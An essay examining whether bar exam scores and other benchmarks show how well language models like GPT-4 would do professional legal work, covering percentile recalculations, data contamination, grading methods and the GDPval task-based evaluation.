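A good bar exam score suggests that a candidate knows the law and can reason with it, which in turn suggests that the candidate will serve clients well. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) write that the second inference assumes people apply the skills an exam tests to a wider range of tasks. They call this inference "somewhat dubious" for people and unfounded for language models, which may find shortcuts to the right answer.

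Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gives three reasons to doubt the bar exam as a measure of a lawyer's competence. The exam tests general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, its multiple-choice questions don't resemble a lawyer's tasks, and GPT-4 had retained so much from its training data that it could in effect take a closed-book exam with the book open. The first two reasons apply to people as much as to models, so only the third helps to show that the exam measures models less well than it measures people.

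A state that licenses lawyers also has evidence about them beyond their exam scores. The typical candidate takes the exam as a last check after at least seven years of higher education, including law school, whereas GPT-4 had no such record.

### Objections and replies

A reader of the 2023 essay objected that people also cram for exams, and that a doctor who aces a test may still do badly with patients. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the comments (now on AI as Normal Technology) that critics had long made this complaint about human exams. They thought it applied more strongly to language models, which "do orders of magnitude more memorization than any human possibly could."

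That reply describes a difference of degree, and memory is still useful, since a lawyer who remembers more law is a better lawyer. Memorization misleads an examiner only when recall is taken as a sign of something else, such as the ability to reason about an unfamiliar case. Another reader pointed out that doctors have to complete a long residency after their exams. A hospital could likewise put a model through a supervised trial.

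Other readers asked why a test of a concrete qualification should count for a person but not for a machine. The standard answer used the driving test as an example. The test covers a short route on ordinary roads, so a self-driving car might pass it and still not cope with snow or a construction site. An examiner can leave snow out of a human learner's test because the learner will probably slow down in it or stay at home.

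Written exams rely on similar shortcuts. Exam boards reuse questions partly because most people would find it easier to learn the subject than to memorize 25 years of old papers, but memorizing may be easier for a language model. Examiners can still test machines on concrete tasks, but the test has to cover the conditions in which the machine will work, because they can't fill the gaps with assumptions about people.

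Exams may still be useful for ranking models. On the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 got 75.7% right, an early version of ChatGPT got 49.2% and GPT-3.5 got 45.1%. GPT-4 led in all seven subjects. But the ranking could mislead if one model had seen more of the questions than another.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish progress in methods (what models are capable of) from progress in applications (products that people can use). They argue that benchmarks are useful for measuring the first but that people have often mistaken them for measures of the second. On this view, the bar exam showed that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5, but not how close either model was to matching a lawyer.

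### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

The bar exam is a good test of the objection because some parts are closer to legal practice than others. The 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points, the six essays 120 and the two performance tests 80. In a performance test, candidates receive a file of documents and a small library of legal sources, and must write something a lawyer might write, such as a memo.

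*GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, by the law professor Daniel Katz and three colleagues, describes how they gave GPT-4 the exam. The exam was less new than Narayanan and Kapoor had assumed, because only the essays and performance tests came from July 2022. The multiple-choice questions came from earlier exams, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners had released them as a practice test in 2021, the year of GPT-4's training cutoff. Although candidates have to buy that practice test and OpenAI's contamination check had flagged none of it, only half of the points came from material that was certainly published after the cutoff.

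For the written sections, Katz's team gave GPT-4 one part of each question at a time. Two members of the team, a law professor and a practicing attorney, compared each answer with good answers that state bars had published and agreed on a mark out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tests, and most states treat a four as a pass.

The performance tests are directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a model has little to draw on when the law is new. Each test supplies its own law, and candidates must set aside what they know of actual law. Katz's team expected the tests to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays, but it earned 70% of the points on both. In one test, it correctly concluded that a court could annul a marriage but could not divide property outside its borders. This is some evidence that GPT-4 could work with unfamiliar material, though the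 underlying legal problem was standard and the graders knew they were marking a model.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners doesn't publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The most likely source is a set of charts that Illinois published for its own, similar exam until 2019. The chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers.

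Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's rank among other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July test takers | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time test takers | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

The February and July figures come from the Illinois charts. For first-time takers, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, twice the national average for first-timers on the multiple-choice half. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate, using σ = (x − μ) / z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the z-score for the share of people who failed. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations,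 above the mean, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

The rank among people who passed follows from this. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-timers, so it beat 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his results section gives the 45th. In his more detailed table, the 48th belongs to a score of 300.)

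The 15th percentile for writing is less reliable. To calculate it, Martínez removed everyone with a writing score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them would have passed because of their multiple-choice answers, so GPT-4's true rank was probably a little higher.

Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. But the score depended on how the prompt was worded. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples, which moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile among first-time takers.

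He did not regrade the writing but criticized how Katz's team had graded it. The team had no official scoring guide or training as bar exam graders, and did not at first grade blind. Peers who looked at selected answers gave them the same marks or higher, but these peers presumably had no official guide either. If the writing score was nine points too high, GPT-4's rank on that half would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test takers. The pass itself is fairly safe, because the score would have to be 28 points too high before GPT-4 failed in most states.

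Most of this corrects OpenAI's percentile and doesn't affect the argument about construct validity. If the exam measures the wrong thing, that is a problem whether GPT-4 scored at the 62nd percentile or the 90th. The gap between the exam's two halves is more relevant. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-time test takers overall, but that figure doesn't show that it beat 79% of them on multiple choice and only 42% on writing.

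Martínez told the New York State Bar Association, in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, that GPT-4's weak essays indicate that language models struggle with work closer to what lawyers do every day. The performance tests are evidence against this, because they are the part of the exam closest to daily practice and GPT-4 did as well on them as on the essays.

### What is hard to measure

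In their later paper on law, Kapoor and colleagues explain why good evidence about professional work is scarce. They compare legal tasks by whether there is a clear correct answer and whether the information needed to reach it is available. Sorting requests for help by area of law meets both conditions, so researchers can check a model's answers against lawyers' labels. Drafting a court filing has no single correct answer, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Predicting how a court will rule depends on facts that may not be in the documents.

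The tasks that would change the legal profession most are among the hardest to test, so claims about them are the easiest to exaggerate. Reiter (2025) agrees in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* and warns researchers not to fixate on what is easy to measure. Kapoor and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in the design of tests and watching how people use the tools. They also suggest starting with narrow jobs such as error checking. The US Social Security Administration, for example, already uses software that flags draft decisions that fail to address one of the applicant's medical claims.

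The problem extends beyond law. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% took material from human exams or other existing sources. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

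A test designed for people can mislead about a model's abilities even when its questions haven't leaked. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which language models have struggled with.

The review examined how researchers justify their benchmarks. It did not test whether scores predict performance at work, and it left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the evidence is often missing, but a benchmark with no published justification could still predict that performance well.

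### Tests built from real work

OpenAI has since built a test much closer to what the 2023 essay asked for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison.

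The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

The models' mistakes are as informative as the score. Over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. This supports the second objection, because a bar exam would not reveal such errors. Examiners can assume that a person would notice black squares on the page. But these were not failures of deep reasoning, and a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work removed the black squares and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors to 64%.

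GDPval also leaves out much of a job. Each task comes with its full context, whereas professionals often have to find out what the client needs, and the models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. The test also excludes tasks that require talking to other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. A GDPval score is better evidence of how a model will do at a job than a bar exam score, but it is still incomplete.

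Narayanan and Kapoor most wanted studies of professionals working with AI. GDPval offers a calculation instead. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a seven-hour task, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole task themselves if the result isn't good enough. If the model succeeds 47.6% of the time, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours.

The saving depends on the expert noticing bad work, which doesn't always happen. Courts have sanctioned several lawyers for filing documents with information that a language model had made up. Narayanan has since emphasized reliability more. In slides on AI as normal technology, he lists construct validity and the gap between capability and reliability as reasons that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

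### Is replacing professionals still "far-fetched"?

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched". The idea is no longer far-fetched for individual pieces of work. By 2025, experts comparing a model's work with a professional's on GDPval preferred the model's or rated the two equal nearly half the time, and OpenAI's models had been improving on it at a roughly steady rate. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the figure probably understates what current models can do.

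Replacing a whole profession depends on more than ability. The American company DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" and in January 2023 offered a million dollars to any lawyer who would repeat its arguments before the Supreme Court, but it soon backed down. Several US laws forbid practicing law without a license, however well someone would do on the exam.

Kapoor and colleagues also recall a 2011 New York Times headline about cheaper software replacing "armies of expensive lawyers". By early 2024, the number of lawyers in the US had grown by 8%. This is a useful warning about predictions, but weak evidence about today's models, because they can draft documents and the 2011 software could only search them.

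In a later paper on legal services, which Narayanan discussed with Lawfare, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may not make those services as much cheaper as many people predict. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to their broader thesis, grants that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness and that adoption can be slow, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. They could therefore be right that exam scores are a poor guide to how a model will do at work, even if their expectations about AI turn out to be wrong.
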